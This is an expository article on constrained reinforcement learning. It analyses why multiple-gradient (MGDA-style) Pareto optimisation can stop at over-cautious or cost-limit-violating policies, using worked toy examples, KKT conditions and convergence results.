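# Why gradient-based Pareto optimisation can settle on poor or constraint-violating policies in constrained reinforcement learning

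## Return, cost limits and Pareto-optimal policies

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which counts whatever the designer wants to keep rare, such as collisions or trips into a forbidden zone. The agent must then collect as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost under a set limit.

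One family of methods treats reward and cost as two objectives and, at each training step, updates the policy in a direction that improves both. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Adaptive Pareto Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argued that such methods can settle on a policy that earns almost no reward, or on one that exceeds the cost limit. Evaluating this argument requires a few definitions, especially that of a Pareto-optimal policy.

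### The constrained decision process

A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule of behaviour: for every state $s$ of the environment it assigns a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each available action $a$. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training means changing the network's parameters $\theta$. A run of the policy produces a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$ at each time step $t$. The *return* $J_R$ is the expected sum of rewards, and $C$ is the expected sum of costs:

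$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks whatever arrives later. The designer sets a cost limit $d$, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d.$$

The name for this set-up is a constrained Markov decision process; "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace it to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. A policy with $C(\pi)\le d$ is *feasible*. (Readers who open the paper by Zhou and colleagues will find the signs reversed: there cost counts as a negative number that must stay above a negative threshold. The problem is the same.)

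Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) argue in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that, for many applications, it is easier to specify a reward and some constraints than to design a reward that produces the right behaviour by itself. For example, a designer may well know how many collisions per thousand trips are tolerable, but not how large a penalty to subtract from the reward for each collision.

The limit applies to an average over many runs, so a feasible policy may still crash occasionally. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead or a maximum torque on a robot's joint. Everything below concerns averaged constraints.

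For a small problem with known dynamics, linear programming finds an optimal policy exactly. It solves for how often the policy visits each state-action pair, since both return and cost are linear in those frequencies. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy may have to be random, because mixing actions can meet the cost limit exactly when a fixed choice would exceed it. When the states are camera images or a robot's joint angles, the linear programme becomes too large to solve, so researchers use gradient-based methods instead.

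The *policy gradient* is the direction in parameter space that raises the return fastest. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives for the REINFORCE algorithm, averaged over runs, it reads

$$g_R=\nabla_\theta J_R=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted reward that the agent collects from step $t$ onward. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ is the parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely, and $G_t$ sets how strongly to apply it. A step along $g_R$ therefore makes actions that led to high returns more probable and, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts the other half, makes actions that led to low returns less so. The formula goes back to Williams (1992) and Sutton and colleagues (2000), who proved versions of it independently according to *A Survey of Reinforcement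 Learning For Economics* (2026). Its practical appeal is that the agent can estimate it from its own runs, without a model of how the environment works.

Replacing rewards with costs and flipping the sign gives $g_C$, the direction that lowers cost fastest. If the parameters move a small distance $\eta$ in some direction $v$, return rises by about $\eta\, g_R\cdot v$ and cost falls by about $\eta\, g_C\cdot v$. So $v$ improves both when it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with each gradient. When $g_R$ and $g_C$ are more than 90 degrees apart, following either one harms the other objective, which is called *gradient conflict*. These relationships hold only near the current parameters, so the gradients can't be used to tell whether a much better policy exists beyond nearby worse ones.

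### Dominance and the front

One policy *dominates* another if its return is at least as high, its cost is at least as low, and it is strictly better on one of the two. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it. The *Pareto front* is the set of return and cost pairs that Pareto-optimal policies achieve.

Take an invented delivery robot that has only five policies to choose from, with a cost limit of 25.

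| Behaviour | Return | Cost | Dominated? | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked at the depot | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Creeps along empty streets | 60 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Drives at moderate speed | 80 | 25 | No | Yes |
| Races | 95 | 60 | No | No |
| Weaves through pedestrians | 50 | 30 | Yes | No |

Creeping dominates weaving because it has a higher return and a lower cost. The four behaviours other than weaving all lie on the Pareto front. Dominance can't rank parking against racing, since parking has a lower cost and racing has a higher return. Choosing among the four requires the cost limit, and with $d=25$ the best choice is moderate speed.

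The constrained problem has a solution on the Pareto front. Suppose $\pi^*$ has the highest return of all feasible policies and some $\pi'$ dominates it. Then the cost of $\pi'$ is no higher than that of $\pi^*$, so $\pi'$ is also feasible, and its return is at least as high. Since no feasible policy has a higher return than $\pi^*$, the two returns must be equal and $\pi'$ must have a lower cost. Therefore, among the feasible policies tied for the highest return, the one with the lowest cost is Pareto-optimal.

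A Pareto-optimal policy need not solve the constrained problem for a given limit. The parked robot is on the front, but it is a very poor solution when $d=25$. It would be the right one when $d=0$, as racing would be when $d=60$. Every Pareto-optimal policy solves the constrained problem whose limit equals that policy's own cost, because any policy with a higher return within that limit would dominate it. A training method that reaches the front has therefore solved the problem for some limit, though perhaps not the one the designer set. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues use this link between the front and constrained problems in Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, a method that breaks the search for the whole front into a sequence of single-objective constrained problems.

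Zhou and colleagues call a policy *Pareto-feasible* if it is Pareto-optimal and within the cost limit, and they say constrained learning needs such policies. This definition excludes the racing robot but not the parked one, which is Pareto-optimal and has no cost. Three of the five behaviours in the table are Pareto-feasible, but two of those earn less return than the limit would allow.

Unless they state otherwise, Zhou and colleagues use "Pareto-optimal" in a local sense, meaning that no policy with *nearby parameters* dominates. They note that local and global optimality are guaranteed to coincide only when both objectives (return, and cost with its sign flipped) are concave functions of the parameters, roughly a landscape with a single hill, and that deep reinforcement learning hardly ever satisfies this condition. A locally Pareto-optimal policy can therefore be far below the true front.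 Suppose the delivery robot could serve a few customers along a private lane with no hazards. Staying parked would then be globally dominated, because the lane offers some return at the same zero cost, but it might still be locally Pareto-optimal if no small change of parameters led the robot to the lane.

### Averaging the gradients

The standard method for improving several objectives at once is the *multiple gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA). At each step, it finds the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients, using nonnegative weights that sum to one, and moves the parameters along it. With two objectives, the possible averages form the line segment between the tips of $g_R$ and $g_C$, and the update direction is the point on that segment closest to the origin. If this shortest vector is zero, the method stops at a *Pareto-stationary point*. Otherwise, a small enough step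 along it improves every objective.

Gradient-based Pareto optimisation is older than its use in machine learning. Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, extended steepest descent to several criteria without requiring weights or a ranking, and showed that the method converges to points that meet certain necessary conditions for Pareto optimality. They proposed a different procedure for problems with constraints. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, showed how to find a direction that improves all criteria at once from a point that is not Pareto-optimal, and proved that the resulting algorithm converges to a Pareto-stationary point. His 2009 report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, had described the algorithm as a "cooperative" phase that improves all criteria until the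 design reaches the Pareto set. The engineer could then stop or continue with a competitive phase that trades the criteria off against each other.

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, applied MGDA to deep networks that learn several tasks with shared parameters, on problems from recognising pairs of overlapping digits to labelling street scenes. Computing a separate gradient for every task takes a lot of computation in a large network, so they derived an approximation that needs a single backward pass. They aimed for Pareto optimality because two solutions that are each better on a different task cannot be ranked without knowing how much each task matters, and usually nobody knows that. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the desired trade-off through the limit $d$, but plain MGDA does not use $d$ in its update. A run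 with a limit of 25 and a run with a limit of 50 therefore take the same path if they have the same start and the same random numbers.

### The claim and its two errors

Researchers outside reinforcement learning already knew part of this problem. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) credits Lin and colleagues with observing in 2019 that MGDA finds only one of many Pareto-optimal solutions, with no guarantee that it will be acceptable to the user. Zhou and colleagues extended the point to cost limits. They write that gradient-based Pareto methods "tend to stick to known Pareto-optimal solutions" even when those solutions are bad. Their examples are a self-driving car that achieves the greatest safety by never moving and a racer that breaks the record but crashes.

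The paper introducing GCPO (gradient-adaptive constrained policy optimization) attributes these failures to two features of the update, both of which GCPO modifies. The update favours the shorter gradient, and it must improve return and cost together, so it can never give up some return to get back under the cost limit. One mathematical example would prove that these methods can settle on poor or constraint-violating policies, but the claim that they "tend" to do so depends on how often it happens with real networks and tasks, which only experiments can show.

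A policy can keep to the cost limit $d$ but earn too little return, like the parked car, or earn a high return but break the limit, like the racer. Breaking the limit is easy to detect by running the policy many times and comparing its average cost with $d$. Detecting too low a return would require knowing the best return any feasible policy could earn, which is unknown in large problems. Experimenters can only compare a policy that seems too cautious with the policies other methods have found. A policy below the Pareto front can also make both errors, like the weaving robot, which breaks the limit and still earns less than the robot that creeps.

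How to rank the errors is a choice. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that keeps it. The parked car therefore beats the racer, even if the racer exceeds the limit only slightly. This seems right when cost measures injuries to people, but rather harsh when the estimate of $C$ is noisy.

A later paper, *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024), describes the same two errors in a different method. The method alternates between raising return under a cost budget and cutting cost while holding return. Ma, Ji and Gao warn that this alternation may converge to a locally Pareto-optimal policy whose cost is above the desired limit or far below it. They therefore aim to reach the Pareto front first, then add a separate training stage to move along it until the cost matches the limit. Their warning suggests that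 the errors come more from aiming for the front without a target on it than from anything specific to averaging gradients.

### Methods with the limit built in

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning puts $d$ into the update from the start. *Lagrangian methods* replace the constrained problem with

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(C(\pi)-d)\big],$$

and alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$, which, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, tends to rise while the policy violates the constraint and to fall otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation" and warns that the two updates can oscillate, with the policy over the limit whenever the price reacts too slowly.

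Multi-objective methods can account for cost limits. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) treats reward and costs as separate objectives and learns which weighting of them meets the constraints. It recovers the Lagrangian method as a special case. The Pareto methods that ignore the limit are those that choose their weights from the gradients alone.

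*Trust-region methods* restrict each update to a region of policies close to the current one, where estimates made from recent runs are still reliable. The best known for constrained problems is constrained policy optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues. Among the policies in the region whose estimated cost is at most $d$, CPO picks the one with the highest estimated return. Achiam and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far one such update can overshoot the limit, and this bound shrinks as the region does. In practice, according to *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it by a large margin, partly because its cost estimates are noisy and partly because the constraint doesn't affect the update until the policy is close to the limit.

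## Where a method that must improve both objectives stops

MGDA changes the policy only when a small step can both raise return and lower cost, and it stops wherever no such step exists. Simple algebra describes all of these stopping points. Some are good policies, but the algebra gives no reason to expect that MGDA will stop at one of those.

### When the step is zero

Write $\Delta=\beta\, g_R+(1-\beta)\,g_C$ for MGDA's update direction, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Because $\Delta$ is already the shortest such average, moving its tip slightly towards the tip of either gradient can't shorten it. In symbols,

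$$\Delta\cdot g_R\ge\|\Delta\|^2\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta\cdot g_C\ge\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

So a small step of size $\eta$ along $\Delta$ raises return and lowers cost, each by at least about $\eta\|\Delta\|^2$.

If $\Delta=0$, no direction $v$ improves both objectives to first order, meaning by an amount proportional to the step size. Such a direction would need both $g_R\cdot v>0$ and $g_C\cdot v>0$, so any weighted average of them would also be positive. But with the weights that MGDA found, the average is $\Delta\cdot v=0$. MGDA thus keeps improving both objectives until it reaches a Pareto-stationary policy, where it stops. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) gives the same description for any number of objectives.

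There are two ways for a weighted average of $g_R$ and $g_C$ to be zero:

- The gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Their lengths may differ, since the weights make up the difference. If $g_R$ is three times as long as $g_C$, a weight of 1/4 on $g_R$ and 3/4 on $g_C$ cancels them.
- One of the gradients is itself zero. Putting all the weight on it gives the zero vector, whatever the other gradient is.

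Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, call a stop with opposed gradients a "conflict equilibrium". In their example, a single parameter $\theta$ must minimise two losses, $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. At $\theta=\tfrac12$ the gradients are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so MGDA stops even though neither loss is at its minimum. They regard this as a failure because they study problems where one loss matters more than the other. If both losses mattered equally, $\theta=\tfrac12$ would be a reasonable compromise, and no other value of $\theta$ lowers both losses. Whether a stop is a failure depends on what the designer wanted, and in constrained reinforcement learning the designer expresses this through $d$.

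### The racer and the missing limit

MGDA's update does not use the limit $d$, so its stopping condition does not either. The condition depends only on the gradients of return and cost, not on the current cost $C(\pi)$. These gradients describe how return and cost would change, not how large they are.

Suppose a racing policy has a cost of 60 when the limit is 25, and its two gradients are opposed. A step along $g_C$ would bring the cost down towards the limit, but MGDA doesn't take it because it would also lower return. Zhou and colleagues write that a search which reaches an infeasible Pareto-optimal policy "has no chance to escape". MGDA would also stop at a policy with the same two gradients and a cost of 20, but that policy is within the limit, so the designer might be quite happy with it.

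Comparing this with the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, shows exactly what is missing. Under mild assumptions, a solution of the constrained problem must have a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ such that

$$g_R+\lambda\, g_C=0,\qquad C(\pi)\le d,\qquad \lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big)=0 .$$

Dividing the first equation by $1+\lambda$ gives MGDA's stopping condition with $\beta=1/(1+\lambda)$. MGDA has no counterpart to the other two conditions. The inequality $C(\pi)\le d$ would rule out the racer. The last equation allows a positive $\lambda$ only when the policy uses its entire cost allowance, so it would rule out a cautious policy that stops below the limit because its gradients are opposed. The two errors in the claim by Zhou and colleagues therefore match these two missing conditions.

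### The parked car

The parked car is a more extreme case, because it doesn't even satisfy the first equation. Costs in this setting are never negative, so a policy with zero expected cost is at the minimum of $C$. If $C$ is smooth and the parameters are free to move in every direction, its gradient is zero there, so $g_C=0$ and MGDA stops. It stops however large $g_R$ is, even if driving carefully would also have zero expected cost.

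The car and the racer both appear in a made-up problem with one parameter, a vehicle's speed $\theta$. Return is $4-(\theta-2)^2$, which peaks at speed 2. Cost is zero up to speed 1 and $(\theta-1)^2$ above it. The limit on cost is $d=0.25$.

| Speed | Return | Cost | Why MGDA stops | Quality of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $g_C=0$ | Feasible, but speed 1 dominates it |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | $g_C=0$ | Feasible and Pareto-optimal |
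| 1.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 | Gradients opposed | Best feasible policy |
| 1.8 | 3.96 | 0.64 | Gradients opposed | Pareto-optimal, over the limit |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | $g_R=0$ | Pareto-optimal, over the limit |

MGDA doesn't move from any speed up to 2. From a higher speed, slowing down raises return and lowers cost, so MGDA slows the vehicle towards speed 2, where the cost is four times the limit. MGDA ends at the best feasible policy only if it starts there.

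The example is an easy optimisation problem. Return has a single hill and cost has a single valley, so local and global Pareto optimality coincide. A flat region in the cost is enough to leave the car parked, even without the complicated landscape of a neural network.

Zhou and colleagues define a *Pareto direction* as one that improves at least one objective to first order without harming the other. At speed 0, $g_R$ meets this definition, since $g_R\cdot g_R>0$ and $g_C\cdot g_R=0$. A method that followed the definition literally would make the car start driving. MGDA takes no step because it looks for a direction that strictly improves both objectives, and a cost of zero cannot be reduced. The car in their opening example is therefore stuck because of how MGDA computes its step, even though a Pareto direction still exists.

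From a policy where $g_C=0$, a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_R$ raises return by roughly $\eta\|g_R\|^2$, while any increase in cost is of order $\eta^2$. If the cost limit is positive, a small enough step therefore raises return and keeps the policy feasible.

How often is the cost gradient exactly zero? Many policies give every action some positive probability, and such a policy has an expected cost of exactly zero only if no sequence of actions it could take ever costs anything. A trained agent would more often be close to zero cost. This still matters, since $\Delta$ is never longer than the shorter of the two gradients, so a tiny $g_C$ means a tiny step. Sampling can also produce exact zeros. If none of the runs in a batch incurs a cost, the REINFORCE estimate of $g_C$ is a sum of zeros, and MGDA makes no use of what the batch revealed about reward. (Learned estimates of future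 cost contain errors, so an agent that relies on them may still move.)

### Weak, local and global optimality

A policy that keeps the car parked can be on the Pareto front, or many other policies can dominate it. Distinguishing these cases requires four concepts, and the parked car illustrates how the concepts differ.

| Notion | Requirement | Does speed 0 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-stationary | No direction improves both objectives to first order | Yes |
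| Weakly Pareto-optimal | No policy is strictly better on both objectives | Yes |
| Locally Pareto-optimal | No policy with nearby parameters dominates it | No |
| Globally Pareto-optimal | No policy anywhere dominates it | No |

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) defines *weak* Pareto optimality alongside full optimality and stationarity. Weak Pareto optimality is a very loose requirement when cost can't go below zero. Every zero-cost policy meets it, however low its return, because no policy can have a strictly lower cost. To be fully Pareto-optimal, a zero-cost policy must also have the highest return of any zero-cost policy.

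Pareto stationarity is an even weaker condition. Ye and Liu (2021), in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*, describe it as necessary for local Pareto optimality, and a small example shows why it isn't sufficient. Suppose a policy has two parameters $x$ and $y$, with return $x+y^2$ and cost $5+x-y^2$ near the origin. At $x=y=0$, $g_R$ points along increasing $x$ and $g_C$ along decreasing $x$, so they cancel and MGDA stops. Yet changing $y$ to 0.1 raises return by 0.01 and lowers cost by 0.01. This improvement doesn't show up in the gradients at the origin because it is proportional to $y^2$.

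This stop is fragile because any accidental change in $y$ produces a nonzero update that carries the policy further from the origin. The parked car is much harder to dislodge, because a small change of speed leaves it in the region where cost is flat and $g_C$ is still zero. Zero-cost policies can fill a whole region of parameter space. By contrast, Ye and Liu note that the Pareto set for $m$ objectives is often an $(m-1)$-dimensional surface, which for return and cost would be a curve.

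Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, write that when all objectives are convex (the equivalent, for minimisation, of having a single hill), the Pareto-stationary points are exactly the strict Pareto minimisers, the ones that no other point dominates. The vehicle at speed 0 is a counterexample. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), a survey, gives the weaker result that convexity guarantees a *weak* Pareto minimiser. The difference rarely matters when every loss is strictly curved, but costs in safety problems are often flat at zero over a wide range of behaviour.

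### Finite problems

Return is usually not a concave function of a policy's parameters, so results for convex problems don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, gave a small deterministic example in which it isn't concave even when the policy is just a table of action probabilities. They also proved a lemma that makes up for much of the loss. For problems with finitely many states and actions, where the parameters are the action probabilities themselves and $J$ is the expected discounted sum of a single reward, the lemma implies that

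$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\;\max_{\pi'}\,(\pi'-\pi)\cdot\nabla J(\pi).$$

The left side is how far $\pi$ falls short of an optimal policy $\pi^*$. The maximum on the right is the largest first-order gain from shifting $\pi$'s probabilities towards those of another policy. The factor $\kappa$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often $\pi^*$ visits a state to how often runs start there. If $\kappa$ is finite and no shift of probabilities gives a first-order gain, the right side is zero and $\pi$ must be optimal.

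The lemma concerns one reward. Extending it to return and cost requires two more short steps, which Agarwal and colleagues do not take.

First, for any Pareto-stationary policy there is a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1 such that no shift of probabilities raises $\beta J_R-(1-\beta)C$ to first order. When the gradients cancel, $\beta$ is the weight at which they do. When some action probabilities are already zero and can't be lowered, such a $\beta$ exists by the minimax theorem. The weighted sum is the return for the single reward $\beta r_t-(1-\beta)c_t$, so by the lemma the policy maximises it.

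Second, a policy that was strictly better on both return and cost would have a larger weighted sum, which is impossible, so the stationary policy is at least weakly Pareto-optimal. If $\beta$ is strictly between 0 and 1, any dominating policy would also have a larger weighted sum, so the stationary policy is fully Pareto-optimal. It can be weakly but not fully Pareto-optimal only when all the weight is on one objective, as in the parked car example, where all the weight is on cost.

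So in a finite problem that meets these assumptions, MGDA can't get stuck at a policy like the one where the delivery robot weaves through pedestrians. It can still stop at the policy where the robot stays parked or the one where it races.

For $\kappa$ to be finite, runs must have some chance of starting in every state that an optimal policy for the weighted reward visits. A delivery robot that always starts at the depot doesn't meet this requirement. Agarwal and colleagues' sharper version of the lemma only requires the current policy to visit those states, but a parked robot doesn't do that either. They also proved a lower bound showing that first-order methods can't avoid some dependence of this kind, even with exact gradients. Intuitively, the gradient contains little information about the value of actions in states the agent never visits.

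### What neural networks lose

The argument for finite problems fails in several ways with neural networks. A table of action probabilities can represent every policy, but a network of fixed size may not be able to. Agarwal and colleagues say that, with such a restricted class of policies, the best one can hope for is to match the best policy in the class. There may also be no small change to the network's weights that shifts the probabilities in a way that improves the policy. The network is then at a stationary point, even though the table would not be.

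Part of the loss comes from how policies turn parameters into probabilities. Discrete-action policies commonly use the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of a score. An optimal policy that always picks one action then requires infinite scores. Agarwal and colleagues point out that gradients become very small near poor policies that are almost deterministic, which they consider a significant practical issue. A near-zero gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is close to optimal or that it almost always picks a bad action.

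*Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* says that, for neural network losses, the algorithms it covers that have a convergence analysis can generally guarantee only a Pareto-stationary point, which need not lie on the Pareto front. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is NP-hard in non-convex problems, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They give this as the reason people settle for stationarity. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that typical control tasks are this hard.

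Varam and AlHajri give a small example of a stationary point that is not optimal. Their two-parameter problem has a primary loss with two local minima, only one of which also minimises a secondary loss. From three starting points, they ran MGDA, a plain weighted sum of the losses, and three other methods for combining gradients. All five ended at a stationary point where the secondary loss was still above zero, though a point that minimised both losses existed. Their own method, which follows the primary gradient and deviates only as far as the secondary loss requires, reached that point from all three starts. They prove no convergence theorem for it, and they chose this single toy problem to illustrate the method, so the result doesn't show how often such failures occur. However, the weighted sum failed in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to MGDA.

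### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Convergence theorems for MGDA bound the length of $\Delta$. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *MGDA Converges Under Generalized Smoothness, Provably*, call a point $\epsilon$-accurate if $\|\Delta\|^2\le\epsilon^2$. Earlier proofs assumed that gradients stay bounded or change at a bounded rate, which often fails when training neural networks. Zhang and colleagues allow the rate of change to grow with the length of the gradient, and show that MGDA reaches an $\epsilon$-accurate point with on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples when gradients are exact, and $\epsilon^{-4}$ when it estimates them.

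The same kind of result exists for actor-critic methods, in which one model (the critic) estimates future rewards and another (the actor) is the policy. *Theoretical Study of Conflict-Avoidant Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the faster variant of one such method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples per task to reach an accuracy of $\epsilon$ plus an approximation error that more samples don't remove. Hairi and colleagues obtain roughly $\epsilon^{-2}$ for a method that also takes a vector of weights from the user, assuming finitely many states and actions and a linear critic. These exponents aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, partly because the 2024 paper bounds $\|\Delta\|^2$ by a multiple of $\epsilon$ where Zhang and colleagues use $\epsilon^2$.

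All of these theorems concern how quickly $\Delta$ shrinks, but a short $\Delta$ is weak evidence of a good policy. Since $\Delta$ is never longer than $g_C$, any policy with $\|g_C\|\le\epsilon$ is $\epsilon$-accurate in the sense of Zhang and colleagues, however much return it could still gain. The parked car has $\Delta=0$, so it meets this criterion for every $\epsilon>0$.

The theorems also do not determine which stationary point the method reaches. Liu and Vicente explain that each Pareto minimiser in a convex problem minimises a weighted sum of the objectives with its own weights, but that the method "cannot anticipate which optimal weights are being approached". They had to work around this in their proofs.

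### How the start constrains the end

Ye and Liu say a key disadvantage of MGDA is that its end point depends in a complicated way on the starting parameters and other settings, which makes it hard to steer towards a point with particular properties. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, where they train language models to satisfy several preferences at once. They write that MGDA may converge to arbitrary stationary points that don't reflect the trade-off the user asked for. Both groups propose methods that take the user's preference into account, so they have some reason to stress the problem, but MGDA's stopping condition supports their objection.

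Predicting the exact end point is indeed hard. Some limits on it are easy to derive, though. With exact gradients and small enough steps, every update raises return and lowers cost, so the final policy is at least as good as the first one on both. This has several consequences for a given limit $d$:

- A run that starts within the limit stays within it. To end up with a racer, MGDA must start over the limit, take steps that are too large, or work from inaccurate gradients.
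- A run that starts over the limit with a higher return than any feasible policy can never become feasible. For the delivery robot with $d=25$, the best feasible return is 80. A start with return 85 and cost 70 can lead to racing, but not to any of the feasible behaviours.
- A run that starts with cost below the limit can never use up the rest of its allowance. If the robot starts with a cost of 5, it ends with a cost of at most 5, even though the limit is 25.

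The last consequence seems to me the most damaging for MGDA as a constrained method.

The best feasible policy usually has a cost equal to the limit $d$, since more speed or more risk tends to bring more return. MGDA can't reach such a policy if it starts with a cost below $d$, and it can reach one from above only if the gradients happen to cancel just as the cost falls to $d$.

### What "known" can mean

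In the claim by Zhou and colleagues about "known Pareto-optimal solutions", "known" can mean no more than "already reached", because MGDA does not store good policies and return to them. Its next step depends only on the gradients at the current parameters.

Some methods do keep a record. Liu and Vicente propose one that keeps a list of points, runs several MGDA steps from each, adds the results to the list and deletes every point that another one dominates. The term "known solutions" would literally describe the points on that list. A user with a cost limit could also search the final list for a feasible policy with a high return, which a single MGDA run doesn't allow.

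The term "Pareto-optimal" is also too strong. MGDA stays at the policy that keeps the vehicle at speed 0, which isn't Pareto-optimal even in the local sense that Zhou and colleagues use. The claim is accurate if it refers to Pareto-stationary policies.

It also applies most strictly to the plain update, in which the parameters move only along $\Delta$. Programs often pass the direction to an optimiser such as Adam, which averages over past gradients and rescales each parameter's update separately, so the parameters can keep moving for a while after $\Delta$ reaches zero. Varam and AlHajri measured how far Adam departs from the computed direction in their own method. On 92.3 to 99.8 percent of steps, the actual step matched the computed direction on whether the secondary loss should fall. On the rest it did not, so a guarantee about the direction does not fully carry over to the parameter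 updates.

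## How gradient length steers the update, and two proposed corrections

The lengths of the two gradients determine the direction in which MGDA moves the policy, and so which of the many possible stopping points it reaches. GCPO, the method by Zhou and colleagues, uses gradient rebalancing to change how the lengths affect the update, and weight clipping to let the update reduce return when cost needs to come down.

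### Equal gains

For two gradients, the weight that makes $\beta\,g_R+(1-\beta)\,g_C$ as short as possible has a closed form, which *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* gives as

$$\beta=\frac{(g_C-g_R)\cdot g_C}{\|g_R-g_C\|^2},$$

with 0 in place of any negative value and 1 in place of any value above 1.

Take a policy where $g_R=(1,0)$ and $g_C=(-2,4)$. These gradients conflict, since they are about 117 degrees apart, and $g_C$ is about 4.5 times as long as $g_R$. The numerator is 22 and the denominator is 25, so the weight on return is 0.88. The update direction is

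$$\Delta=0.88\,(1,0)+0.12\,(-2,4)=(0.64,\;0.48).$$

This direction is 37 degrees from $g_R$ but 80 degrees from $g_C$, so MGDA leans strongly towards the shorter gradient.

Return rises at the rate $\Delta\cdot g_R=0.64$ per unit of step size, and cost falls at the same rate, $\Delta\cdot g_C=0.64$. The two rates are equal whenever $\beta$ is strictly between 0 and 1, because the shortest vector then meets the line between the tips of the two gradients at a right angle, so $\Delta\cdot(g_R-g_C)=0$. Theorem 4.2 of Zhou and colleagues is this result in limit form: the ratio of the two improvements goes to 1 as the step size goes to zero.

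The step leans towards the shorter gradient for the same reason that it gives the two objectives equal gains. Liu and Vicente point out that MGDA's problem is the dual of the problem defining Fliege and Svaiter's steepest-descent direction. That direction maximises the smaller of the two gains minus a penalty on the step's length. If return were gaining less than cost, tilting the step towards $g_R$ would raise the smaller gain. An objective with a short gradient improves slowly in every direction, so the step has to tilt a long way towards that gradient before the gains are equal.

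An exception occurs when the gradients point in similar directions and one is much shorter. Then $\beta$ is 0 or 1, the step is the shorter gradient, and the other objective gains at least as much as the one with the shorter gradient. This can't happen when the gradients conflict.

MGDA usually favours increasing return near the peak of return, where $g_R$ tends to be short, and reducing cost near zero cost, where $g_C$ tends to be short. It therefore favours the objective with less room to improve, which fits the claim that MGDA can become either too risky or too cautious. But some very poor policies also have short return gradients, so MGDA can favour return even when return is far from its peak.

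Equal gains also limit what a whole run can achieve. While the gradients conflict and the steps are small, return rises by exactly as much as cost falls. Cost can't fall below zero, so a delivery robot that starts with a cost of 5 can add at most 5 to its return during this phase, even if a policy that earns 60 exists. Return can rise faster than cost falls only on steps where $g_C$ is the shorter gradient and points in much the same direction as $g_R$.

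### The units of cost

The one-to-one trade-off between cost and return comes from the units the designer happened to choose for the cost. There is no reason why avoiding 5 units of cost should be worth exactly 5 units of return.

Suppose the cost in the example above counts collisions, and the designer decides to count them in tens instead. The cost and its limit both shrink by a factor of ten, so the feasible policies and the best policy stay the same. But $g_C$ becomes $(-0.2,\,0.4)$, which is now shorter than $g_R$. The weight on return drops from 0.88 to 0.25, and the step becomes $(0.1,\,0.3)$. Return rises by 0.1 and cost falls by 0.1 tens, which is one collision. MGDA now gains a tenth of a unit of return for every collision it removes, down from one unit before the change.

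A Lagrangian method can compensate for this change because its multiplier can settle at ten times its former value, but MGDA has nothing comparable to adjust. Zhou and colleagues similarly note, in their remark on Theorem 4.2, that return and cost have different scales in most realistic problems, so numerically equal improvements in the two are unbalanced.

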